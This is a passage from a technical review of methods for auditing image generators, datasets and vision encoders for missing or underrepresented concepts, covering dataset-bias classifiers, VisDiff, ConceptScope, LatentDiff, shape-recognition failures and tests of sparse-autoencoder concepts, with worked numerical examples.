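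This search uses no real images, so it lacks the comparison that δ provides. A feature can be rare in generated images because it is rare in life. To call it underrepresented, a researcher has to compare its frequency with that in the training data or with a chosen target. Sreelatha and colleagues give an example of a comparison with training data from earlier work, in which the LAION images of teachers had nearly equal numbers of men and women but the generated ones were heavily skewed.

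Measuring distinctiveness with CLIP also creates a blind spot. If only 2% of generated dogs faced right but CLIP embedded both directions almost identically, d would be close to zero and the method would rank the feature near the bottom.

Their definition of a minority attribute also excludes attributes with a probability of zero, because they assume the model doesn't represent them. The steering experiments cast doubt on this assumption, because a model can represent something that prompts fail to produce. Bohacek and colleagues' comparison can detect a complete absence if the score is sensitive enough, so the two methods cover different cases.

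Finding the rare features matters because reducing the common ones doesn't automatically restore the rest. When Sreelatha and colleagues suppressed a dominant attribute, some of the remaining attributes increased more than others. They could make specific rare attributes more common by adding them to the prompt, but someone has to identify those attributes first.

### Audits that start from a list

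Researchers can also decide in advance what a generator should be able to draw. *Exposing Blindspots*, by Seo, Choi and colleagues, did this for culture, with prompts covering six countries, 36 subcategories and different historical periods. It tested text-to-image and image-editing models, and evaluated the results using standard automatic measures, a metric that combined questions about each image with curated cultural knowledge, and judgments by reviewers from those countries.

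When the prompt named no country, the models tended to produce modern scenes that looked American. They also blurred the differences between neighbouring countries. Editing models often changed the colours or added generic props without adapting the rest of the scene to the requested country and period. When the researchers edited an image repeatedly, its cultural accuracy declined according to both the reviewers and the cultural metric, even though conventional metrics stayed flat or improved.

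A concept count would probably miss some of these failures. A dress might activate the right concepts for cloth, pattern and colour but belong to the wrong century, and DINOv2 may not have learned enough from images alone to detect the error. A list, however, can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to include, and an auditor is unlikely to think of writing a test for the white parts of documents.

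The prompts also test different things. Seo and colleagues test what a model draws when the user doesn't name a country, which reveals its defaults. The bird feeder test covers what it draws when the user names the object. A generator could draw streets correctly for every country named in a prompt and still make nearly every street look American when no country is named.

### Newer generators

The four generators that Bohacek and colleagues tested date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores don't show what current systems suppress. Sreelatha and colleagues included a more recent model, FLUX.1-schnell, but looked for rare features within its output rather than comparing it with real images. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing concepts in a newer type of generator.

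Tests based on lists have covered more of the recent systems. *ImagenWorld* (Sani, 2026) evaluates image generators on realistic tasks, with human judges who also explain the errors. Closed commercial systems did best overall, but carefully chosen training data helped an open model, Qwen-Image, narrow the gap on text-heavy tasks. Vision-language models approximated the human rankings fairly well, with agreement of up to 0.79, but were worse at identifying specific errors. These results suggest that at least some omissions depend on the data and may have been fixed in newer models, but an overall ranking can't show whether bird feeders or white backgrounds are among those fixed.

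Repeating the concept count on a current model would take fairly little compute. Bohacek and colleagues needed about 20 GPU-hours to generate the images for each model and three more to calculate the scores. They have also released the SAE. The method uses only a generator's images, so it would also work on a closed system.

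## Comparing datasets concept by concept, 2024 to 2026

The comparison that reveals a generator's missing concepts also works between two sets of real photographs. Long before researchers counted concepts, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers to tell which of twelve datasets an image came from, and the classifiers were often right. They also found that a recognition model trained on one dataset tended to do poorly on the others.

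### Guessing the dataset

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger and supposedly more diverse collections. They took a million training images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from the web archive Common Crawl). A network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

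The network could have relied on traces unrelated to content, such as how each source compresses its files. To check, Liu and He damaged all the images before training. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blurring and 68.4% with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They also split YFCC at random into three false "datasets", and accuracy on new images fell to chance, so the network had learned real differences between the original datasets.

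A linear classifier also detected these differences in the embeddings of MAE, a self-supervised encoder trained only on ImageNet and not on any of the three datasets. It identified an image's source dataset with 76.2% accuracy.

A classifier can tell two datasets apart with high accuracy even if no single concept is much more common in one than in the other. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of dataset A's images and 1% of dataset B's. A classifier that answers "A" when it sees the concept and "B" otherwise is right for 10% of A's images and 99% of B's, or 54.5% overall. With ten such concepts that occur independently, a classifier that answers "A" when it sees any of them is right 77.8% of the time. An accuracy of 84.7% could therefore come from many modest differences, and we can't tell from the accuracy alone what they are.

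### What gives a dataset away

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the properties behind this result. They reduced the images from the same three datasets to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What remains of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
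| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Map of object classes | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

Outlines distinguished the datasets better than object classes did, but the datasets don't necessarily differ more in shape than in content. Outlines also keep much of the content, since people can recognise a car from its outline, while the object-class map loses anything outside its 150 classes.

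To describe the differences, Zeng and colleagues ran object detectors on the images and had language models summarise captions. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people. DataComp has more products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC falls between the two. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) separately supports the YFCC result by reporting that "outdoor" is the most common concept in the full collection, with about 44 million observations.

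DataComp's images also contained the fewest kinds of object on average. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its filtering may be responsible, because DataComp's creators kept images whose embeddings were close to those of ImageNet photographs, which tend to centre on one object. If so, choosing images by their similarity to ImageNet reproduced ImageNet's gaps in DataComp.

Generators can also reproduce the differences between datasets. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each dataset, and a classifier identified the source dataset of the generated images with 77.6% accuracy. Some of what a generator leaves out may therefore reflect its training data rather than a failure to learn.

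### Describing the difference in words

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, a general method for describing how two sets of images differ. VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set, captions them with BLIP-2 and uses GPT-4 to propose differences between the two lists of captions. After several rounds with new samples, it tests every proposed description on all the images, using CLIP to measure how well each image matches. A description's score is the probability that a random image from the first set matches it better than a random image from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

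To test the method, Dunlap and colleagues built 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga versus people meditating in the mountains, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% and the best of its top five scored 80%. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving half marks for partial matches, and its grades had a 0.80 correlation with human annotators' grades.

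Dunlap and colleagues also applied VisDiff to ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection process. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2, for reasons that remain unclear. VisDiff's top description for ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram", and ImageNetV2's images of dining tables more often showed people posing for a picture. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that these differences come from when the photos were taken, since some of ImageNetV2's date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly.

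The presence of people in photographs can explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Dunlap and colleagues used an object detector to sort ImageNet's photographs and found that a ResNet-50 classifier was 67.2% accurate on those with people and 70.0% accurate on those without. Even if every photograph in ImageNetV2 showed people and none in ImageNet did, this gap would account for less than three points of the drop.

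VisDiff is poorly suited to finding rare differences. If 5% of the images in a set show surfboards, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. At 1%, the chance is 82%. The second stage also favours widespread differences. Even if CLIP recognised a concept perfectly, one that appeared in 10% of the first set and 1% of the second would score only 0.545. Dunlap and colleagues tested less clear-cut sets by swapping 30% of the images between the two sides, and the accuracy of the first answer fell from 63% to 49%. But a property would still appear in 70% of one set and 30% of the other, so this did not test rare differences.

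### Sorting concepts by their relation to the label

Captions can also describe the same thing in different words, such as "blond hair" and "light-colored hair", which makes counting difficult. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) counts SAE concepts instead. It trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs and kept 3,103 of the 32,768 dictionary entries, dropping those that never became strongly active and those that were active almost everywhere. GPT-4o named the remaining entries from their top five images, at a total cost of about $7.

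ConceptScope looks for imbalances within each class of a labelled dataset. It sorts concepts into three types. For sea turtles, a shell is a target concept, because it helps identify the class. Beaches and forests are context concepts, which appear with turtles but aren't needed to recognise them. A context concept that is unusually prominent in the class is a bias concept.

To separate targets from context, the method covers the part of the image where concept c is active, then covers everything except that part. For class y, it computes

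N = mean[ P(y | x) / P(y | x without c) ]

S = mean[ P(y | only c) / P(y | x) ]

A = (N + S) / 2

where P is CLIP's cosine similarity between the picture and the name of the class. N is high if removing the concept makes the picture match the label less well, and S is high if the concept alone is enough for a good match. In one photograph of a freight car, covering the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27. N is therefore 1.25, S is 1.08 and A is about 1.17. Covering the graffiti on the train changed almost nothing, and keeping only the graffiti lowered the similarity, so graffiti counts as context.

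A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. This rule can flag a concept even in a well-balanced class. If five context concepts had average activations of 0.050, 0.051, 0.052, 0.053 and 0.058, the cut-off would be 0.056 and the last would count as a bias. The rule also doesn't account for how common the concept is in other classes, so a background that is equally common in every class could be flagged in all of them, although a classifier couldn't use it to tell the classes apart.

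CLIP's own associations could distort the first step. Choi and Lim pasted photographs of albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, and CLIP gave the ocean versions a higher similarity to the word "albatross" (0.281, against 0.252). The score A still placed the ocean among the context concepts, because it depends on how the similarity changes rather than on its level. Three CLIP models trained on different data also sorted the concepts very similarly, though models trained in the same way may share some associations.

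### How well ConceptScope's concepts match annotations

Choi and Lim tested the concepts on six annotated datasets that cover objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. For each annotated property, they chose the dictionary entry that predicted it best on training images, then measured its F1 score on test images. The chosen entries averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for captions from LLaVA-NeXT and 0.43 for captions from BLIP-2. The entries scored below that average on emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57).

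The comparison favours the SAE, because its entry and threshold were both chosen using labelled examples. A language model judged whether each caption implied the property, without labelled examples. LLaVA-NeXT's captions still did slightly better on actions (0.80, against 0.78 for the SAE).

A second test used datasets with known biases, including NICO++, whose training images link each of six classes to a particular background, such as mammals to rocks. ConceptScope retrieved the ten test images in which each bias concept was most active, and Choi and Lim checked how many showed the right background. Precision was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method and 24% for Domino. ConceptScope examined the training images directly instead of relying on a classifier's errors, as the earlier methods did, so it can also find biases that don't show up as errors on the test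 set.

In datasets without such annotations, ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles were on beaches and 15% were underwater. Necklaces often appeared on mannequins, and bridegrooms often appeared in East Asian settings. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, many ice rinks were in New York City. In Food101, burgers often came with french fries.

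Choi and Lim then divided ImageNet's test images into groups by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the class average, and measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group.

| Target concept | Bias concept | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 1 |
| Strong | Weak | 2 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 |
| Weak | Weak | 4 |

The order suggests that objects are harder to recognize outside their usual surroundings, and harder still when their main features aren't visible. It doesn't prove that the surroundings cause the difference, because photographs of objects in unusual places may also be harder in other ways.

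### Measuring the difference for one concept

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, use SAE concepts to compare two datasets without class labels. Their method passes every image through CLIP and an SAE, then collects each concept's activations in dataset A and dataset B. It compares the two distributions, P and Q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

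KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions over a few possible values is

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(v) log₂[ P(v) / M(v) ]

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

For a simple case, suppose a concept is either present or absent. It is present in 10% of A and 1% of B, so in the mixture M it is present in 5.5%. Then

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.10 log₂(0.10 / 0.055) + 0.90 log₂(0.90 / 0.945) = 0.0862 − 0.0634 = 0.0229

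KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.01 log₂(0.01 / 0.055) + 0.99 log₂(0.99 / 0.945) = −0.0246 + 0.0664 = 0.0418

The divergence is the average of the two, 0.032. This is small on a scale from 0 to 1 because most images in both datasets lack the concept, and its absence is little evidence of which dataset an image came from.

For a concept present in 50% of A and 41% of B, also a gap of nine points, the divergence is only 0.006. The measure therefore gives more weight to a gap of a given size when the concept is rare. But a concept present in 1% of A and absent from B scores 0.005, so it ranks below the shift from 50% to 41%.

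The divergence has no sign, so LatentDiff uses the difference between the average activations to decide which dataset has more of the concept. It also sorts the activations into bins to compare their strength, not just their presence. Flora and colleagues set the bin width with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which uses the spread of the middle half of the values. If a concept is inactive in more than three quarters of the images, that spread is zero, and so is the bin width. Their program presumably handles this case differently, which could affect how it ranks rare concepts.

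LatentDiff names each concept with the closest matches among 20,000 common English words. Before ranking, it discards the 10% of concepts that are most active across both datasets, because these tend to describe what the datasets share. This step could also remove a common concept whose frequency differs between the datasets.

An SAE can't reveal a difference if it has no concept for it, so LatentDiff has a second branch, which trains a small classifier to guess whether an embedding came from dataset A or B. If the datasets are equally large, a 90% probability that an image came from A amounts to an estimate that such images are nine times as common in A as in B. LatentDiff captions the ten most extreme images on each side and asks GPT-5-mini to describe the difference. Unlike VisDiff's random samples, these images are likely to show the rare content.

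### Tests with planted differences

Flora and colleagues built pairs of datasets from COCO in which most images didn't differ. In one pair, both datasets contained many photographs of dogs, but dogs with surfboards appeared only in one and dogs with motorcycles only in the other. The planted content made up about 5% to 50% of the images.

They used a separate text encoder to score each method by the cosine similarity between the planted object's name and the best matching answer. Near misses get partial credit, so when the planted object was a horse, the answer "pasture" scored 0.58. The table also includes three tests on Dunlap and colleagues' image sets, where nearly every image shows the difference.

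| Test | VisDiff | LatentDiff, SAE branch |
|---|---|---|
| Planted objects in COCO | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Dunlap and colleagues' easy pairs | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Medium pairs | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Hard pairs | 0.52 | 0.55 |

LatentDiff had a clear advantage on sparse differences but almost none on the medium and hard pairs. VisDiff's scores tended to fall as the planted content became rarer, with an average correlation of −0.23, while LatentDiff's showed almost no trend (−0.01). This fits VisDiff's reliance on small random samples, although the comparison used only 15 pairs for each of six kinds of object.

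These similarities are hard to interpret as success rates. In a stricter test, LatentDiff's top five answers included the exact planted word in 23.9% of cases, compared with 12.2% for GSCLIP, an earlier method that also uses CLIP's embeddings. Most of the time, then, a reader would have to infer the planted object from a related word.

Three answers from the SAE branch combined with two from the caption branch scored 0.68, higher than five answers from the SAE branch alone (0.55) or the caption branch alone (0.62). Flora and colleagues describe the caption branch as the weaker of the two, citing a score of 0.47, but it scored higher than the SAE branch when each gave five answers. The 0.47 probably counts only one answer.

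In the comparison with VisDiff, LatentDiff took 0.96 hours and VisDiff took 5.4. To test LatentDiff on a larger scale, Flora and colleagues split ImageNet's training set into halves of about 650,000 images and removed a different group of objects from each, with each group making up roughly 1% to 5% of a half. Computing the embeddings took about ten hours on one H100 processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The average similarity fell to 0.41. For missing buildings, the matching concept was called "builder", which might lead a reader to look for construction workers.

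Comparing two halves of the same dataset is also easier than comparing datasets from different sources. In halves of this size, sampling noise adds only about a millionth to the divergence of a yes-or-no concept, so a concept found in 1% of one half and missing from the other stands out with a divergence of 0.005. Between YFCC and DataComp, hundreds of other concepts might differ by more than that. The planted tests show that LatentDiff can detect a missing rare concept when little else has changed, but not that the concept would rank near the top in a comparison of two unrelated datasets.

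### Gaps relative to another dataset and to the world

Flora and colleagues define a missing mode of B as a concept that is much more common in A. This is a relative gap, and it depends on the choice of A. An absolute gap is a concept that is much rarer in the dataset than in the world, or at least in the part of the world where people will use the model. Writing p(c) for the share of images that contain concept c, the two conditions are

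relative gap: p_B(c) ≪ p_A(c)

absolute gap: p_B(c) ≪ p_world(c)

Suppose 10% of the driving photographs in A show snow and 1% of those in B do. The divergence is 0.032, as in the worked example, regardless of where the cars will drive. But if 10% of journeys there involve snow, B has an absolute gap, whereas if only 1% do, B has the right amount of snow and A has too much.

If both datasets had snow in 1% of their photographs, the divergence would be zero even if the cars were going to northern Norway. Adding more datasets helps only if at least one of them contains enough snow. The method in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) has the same limit. It trains a model with a separate set of weights for each dataset's peculiarities and one set, for the "visual world", that all the datasets share. But datasets can also share an omission, and the shared weights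 would then reflect it as if it were true of the world. Khosla and colleagues also left open whether anyone could build an unbiased dataset with limited resources.

A large collection can still represent the world poorly. YFCC has about 100 million images, but *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) reports that it is skewed toward the United States and that some users contributed far more than others. A dataset with the same geographical skew would seem to have no geographical gap when compared with YFCC.

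ImageNet's turtles show how much the result of a comparison depends on the reference. Leatherbacks spend nearly all their lives at sea, so a dataset that shows 75% of them on beaches badly misrepresents where they live. It may still be a fair sample of where people photograph them, since the females come ashore to nest. An app for tourists and an underwater survey would therefore need different reference sets. For some properties, the reference can be other data rather than images, such as weather records that show how often it snows on the roads where a car will drive.

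### Whether filling a gap improves a model

Neither *ConceptScope* nor *LatentDiff* adds the missing images and retrains a model. Liu and He provide some indirect evidence. They trained a self-supervised encoder on each of six datasets, and another on an equal mixture of all six with the same total number of images. They measured each encoder's loss (lower is better) on new images from every dataset.

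The encoder trained on the mixture had the lowest average loss, 1.871, slightly below the 1.912 for CC, the best single dataset. But on each dataset, the encoder trained on that dataset did best. On YFCC, for example, its own encoder had a loss of 1.761, compared with 1.940 for the mixture encoder. The experiment mixed whole datasets instead of filling a particular gap, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better recognition.

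Chen and colleagues ran a closer test, in which a bear classifier improved more with targeted images than with random ones. But they chose the targeted images by looking at the model's errors, and a gap found by comparing datasets may not cause any errors. A classifier built on a pretrained encoder might recognise turtles under water even if few of its own training photographs show them there. Testing it on underwater photographs first would show whether collecting more of them is likely to help.

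## What the reference encoder itself cannot see

Whether the aim is to compare two datasets, find a generator's missing concepts or group a classifier's errors, the methods work only for properties that the reference encoder records. If the encoder gives a left-facing and a right-facing dog the same embedding, anything computed from the embeddings is also the same for both. If g is the encoder and g(x) = g(x′), then

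h(g(x)) = h(g(x′))

for every function h, whether h is a cluster assignment, a cosine similarity to some other image or the strength of a concept. A search that finds nothing can therefore mean that there is no blind spot, or that the encoder has removed the evidence of one.

### Identical and nearly identical embeddings

The same limit applies to whole sets of images. Let P and Q be the distributions of images in two datasets, and P_g and Q_g the distributions of their embeddings. For any encoder,

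JSD(P_g, Q_g) ≤ JSD(P, Q)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which LatentDiff computes for each concept. Suppose every dog in dataset A faces left, every dog in dataset B faces right, and the datasets are otherwise alike. The divergence between the images is 1. If the encoder discards direction completely, the divergence between the embeddings is 0, and collecting more images doesn't change that.

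Slice discovery can partly avoid the problem, because it also uses labels and predictions. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of left-facing dogs and 40% of right-facing ones, and both are equally common. If the embeddings don't record direction, every cluster of dogs has the same expected error rate of 32.5%, so none stands out. But 92% of the misclassified dogs face right, and a person looking through them might notice this without any help from the embeddings.

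Encoders rarely discard a property completely. Suppose a simple classifier trained on the embeddings gets a dog's direction right 65% of the time, a little better than DINOv2's patch features did with cats. If half of the real dogs face left, the classifier labels 50% of them "left". If a generator draws only left-facing dogs, the classifier labels 65% of those "left". The measured gap is 15 points instead of the true 50, but with 10,000 images in each set the standard error is only about 0.7 points, so the gap is still obvious. Faint information can be enough to compare two large sets if someone measures the right property. It is much less useful for grouping individual images, because the classifier mislabels 35% of the dogs.

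### What DINOv2 records

To find out what DINOv2's embeddings contain, Fel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them for three tasks and checked which of their 32,000 concepts each task relied on. The 50 most important concepts for dividing an image into objects were all active along outlines and other boundaries. The important concepts for estimating depth responded to converging lines, soft shadows and changes in texture. They separated these three groups of depth concepts by altering the images, for example by blurring away the shadows, and measuring which concepts changed.

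Fel and colleagues found that recognising many ImageNet classes relied on what they call "Elsewhere" concepts. Such a concept is active across much of the image but not on the object itself, and it disappears when the object is removed. One interpretation is that it means "the object is in this image, but not here". They also consider it possible that the network simply spreads its evidence for the object over the surrounding patches.

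Elsewhere concepts could mislead someone looking for a generator's omissions. If a generator leaves out rabbits, the Elsewhere concept for rabbits becomes less active. A map of that concept highlights the grass around each rabbit, so a researcher could easily report that the generator suppresses grass. Bohacek and colleagues named their concepts partly from such maps. A researcher would discover the mistake by covering the rabbit in a real photograph and checking whether the concept disappears.

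These results can't show what DINOv2 misses, because a dictionary learned from its embeddings has no entry for anything the embeddings lack. The dictionary can also omit things that the embeddings do contain. Fel and colleagues' dictionary leaves just under 12% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained. Many blind spots involve properties that appear in few images and change their embeddings only slightly. The dictionary can leave these out because training minimises the total error, and ignoring them adds almost nothing to it.

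### Concepts as regions

SAEs rely on the assumption that an embedding is a weighted sum of a few separate directions. Fel and colleagues found several signs that this is only partly true of DINOv2. Some dictionary entries were more alike than the assumption predicts, and some formed opposite pairs. Three concepts were weakly active almost everywhere and encoded a patch's position in the image.

They propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis instead. Each property, such as kind of animal, colour or texture, has a set of landmarks. An embedding takes a weighted average of the landmarks within each relevant property, then adds the averages together:

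x = Σᵢ Aᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ ≥ 0 and the entries of zᵢ add up to 1

Aᵢ holds the landmarks of property i, and zᵢ holds their weights. A patch on a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures. Because the weights add up to 1, the weight on "rabbit" can't exceed 1, whereas an SAE concept's activation has no upper limit.

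The idea fits how the network works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs after a linear transformation. In one test, about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the embeddings at least as well as an SAE. Still, Fel and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, and they studied only one network.

If the hypothesis is right, researchers can't tell from the final embeddings alone which properties the network combined. For example, a regular hexagon can be made by adding every point of a triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down, or by adding three line segments in the same way. The same embeddings could therefore come from two properties with three landmarks each or from three properties with two. A count of suppressed concepts would depend on which description the researcher chose. Fel and colleagues suggest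 that signals from inside the network, such as the outputs of separate attention heads, might show which properties were combined.

### Silhouettes and small crosses

Overall shape is the best-documented weakness that many vision networks share. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues changed the overall shape of objects while keeping their local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (2022), Baker and Elder made a similar comparison using animal silhouettes.

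In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger study in iScience. According to the news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. A third kind was filled with small copies of an object, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

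No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette identified the object, people consistently did better than the networks. Models trained on images and text matched people more closely overall, but lost this advantage when the object's global shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crosswords, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. All four are ImageNet categories, so these networks were probably choosing from ImageNet's list. *Studie* (2026), from the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, also reports the failures with crosses.

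These press accounts give no accuracy figures and don't report results for DINOv2 or CLIP separately. A wrong label also doesn't prove that the embedding has lost the outline. The crosses may dominate the classifier's decision even if a different classifier could recover the cat's shape from the same embedding. But methods that rely on cosine similarity would have a problem in either case, because two outlines filled with crosses would probably have more similar embeddings than a cross-filled cat and an ordinary photograph of a cat.

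Other experiments suggest that the weakness isn't equally severe in every network. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, 2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of images made from the same patches, arranged to show a different object in each image. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, so guessing among the nine categories succeeds 1.2% of the time (1/81).

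DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP were among the best networks on this test, so they evidently record some information about how parts fit together. BagNet, a network that uses only small regions of an image, stayed at chance, which suggests that the edges between patches didn't reveal the answers. The scores also predicted how well networks did on other tests that depend on shape.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on captioned images, matched or exceeded human accuracy in its experiments. The studies used different images, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A network can recognise ordinary objects as well as people and still fail when the outline is the only clue. A reference encoder's accuracy on the property being investigated matters more than its overall accuracy.

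### Properties that depend on captions or culture

Captions may also explain some weaknesses with shape. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes vision-language models that struggle with tasks that seem simple, such as separating two overlapping shapes. This may be because their training data name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. That explanation fits CLIP's training, but the tests measured complete models, so the language model could also be responsible.

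An encoder trained on images alone may also miss culturally defined distinctions. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort images by rules. The monkeys could apply many of the rules, such as animate versus inanimate, to new images, but failed on culturally defined ones. In this respect they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. This supports the earlier suspicion that DINOv2 might not show when a generator puts someone in a dress from the wrong century. CLIP may do better if captions mention the difference.

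### Failures that encoders share

Comparing two encoders reveals only where they differ. Suppose CLIP and DINOv2 both give pictures of a cat and a butterfly filled with crosses a similarity of 0.95. SPEC subtracts one encoder's similarities from the other's, so the entry for this pair is (0.95 − 0.95) / n = 0. Two photographs of the same cat would also get 0 if both encoders correctly gave them the same high similarity. RDX also misses the shared error if both encoders rank the cat and the butterfly as close neighbours.

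Adding more encoders helps only if their failures differ. Suppose three encoders each miss 30% of the properties that matter for a task. The probability that all three miss a given property is 2.7% (0.3³) if their failures are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same properties. Averaging the Fréchet distance over six encoders, as Yang and colleagues do, reduces dependence on any one encoder but can't reveal a difference that all six discard.

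Shared failures are plausible because many encoders learn from web photographs, in which an object's texture and outline usually appear together. A network can therefore often recognise the object without using the outline. Kato and colleagues' results suggest that varying the design and training isn't enough to remove the problem. They could detect it because they compared the networks with people.

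### Concepts that split, absorb and merge

When a method uses an SAE, the SAE's dictionary is a second possible source of error. The concepts in it can change with the random seed, a problem that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also acknowledges. A concept that appears suppressed with one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another.

A concept can also split in a larger dictionary, where a single entry for dogs might become separate entries for five groups of breeds. Suppose dogs appear in 100 of 10,000 real images and 50 of 10,000 generated ones. The drop of 50 is about four times its standard error. If the dogs divide equally among five concepts, each concept falls from 20 images to 10, a drop of only 1.8 times its standard error. In a list of 32,000 concepts, changes of that size often occur by chance.

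Absorption is harder to notice, because the general concept remains but stops responding to some of its members. Suppose a dictionary has entries for dogs and for dalmatians, and the dog concept is inactive whenever the dalmatian concept is active. The real dataset has 1,000 images of dogs, 200 of them dalmatians. A generator also produces 1,000 images of dogs, but 500 of them are dalmatians. The dog concept is then active on 800 real images and only 500 generated ones. A researcher could conclude that the generator draws too few dogs, when it draws the right number of dogs but too many dalmatians.

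Concepts that usually appear together can also merge into a single entry. If one entry covers both surfboards and waves, it may stay active when a generator draws the waves but leaves out the surfboards.

### A test with edited photographs

An SAE's concepts can match people's labels without responding to the labelled property. For example, a concept that matches "surfboard" may respond to waves instead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing one thing in an image and checking whether the matching concept's activation changed too.

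The researchers built two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can also edit photographs. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird with one property changed, such as a plain breast that becomes spotted. This set covers 33 classes of bird and 45 properties. In synCOCO, the edit removes one kind of object, such as an umbrella, and keeps the rest of the scene. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and they reviewed the edits by hand.

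They then trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of the original datasets, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. For each labelled property, they used labelled images to choose either the single best concept or a group of up to three. A group counts as active if at least one of its concepts is active. Their score for the edited pairs is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the concepts matched to the added property, and Δ_rem is the average change in those matched to the removed one. Suppose 100 birds change from plain to spotted. The "spotted" group switches on for 60 birds and off for five, so Δ_add is 0.55. The "plain" group switches off for 40 and on for ten, so Δ_rem is −0.30. The score is 0.85 out of a possible 2. In synCOCO, which only removes objects, the highest possible score is 1.

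Klotz and colleagues also tested untrained SAEs and random activations, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both. Some existing measures didn't pass this check. One, based on whether an SAE preserves each embedding's nearest neighbours, scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

The table shows how the results for CLIP changed with dictionary size in four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active concepts.

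| Type of SAE | Match with bird labels | Response to edited birds | Response to removed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 entries | Similar pattern to the match | Declined in the larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar pattern to the match | Best at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaked early, then fell sharply | Declined in the larger dictionaries |
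| JumpReLU | Rose up to 4,096 after an early dip | Roughly stable | Declined only at 4,096 |

On the bird data, a researcher who judged the TopK dictionaries only by how well they matched the labels would have chosen a large one, although its concepts responded less reliably when the bird's appearance changed. When objects were removed, how well an SAE matched the labels didn't predict how well it responded.

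Simple classifiers trained directly on the embeddings matched the bird labels much better than any of the SAEs did. The embeddings therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate in individual concepts, so comparing concepts can miss a blind spot even when the encoder captures the relevant property.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this doesn't show that a dictionary of 32,000 concepts is too large for DINOv2. Their largest dictionary was about an eighth of that size, they trained on much smaller collections than ImageNet, and none of their four SAE types was archetypal. Their test also depends on Flux2, which may change details that the labels don't cover, although concepts matched to unedited properties remained stable.

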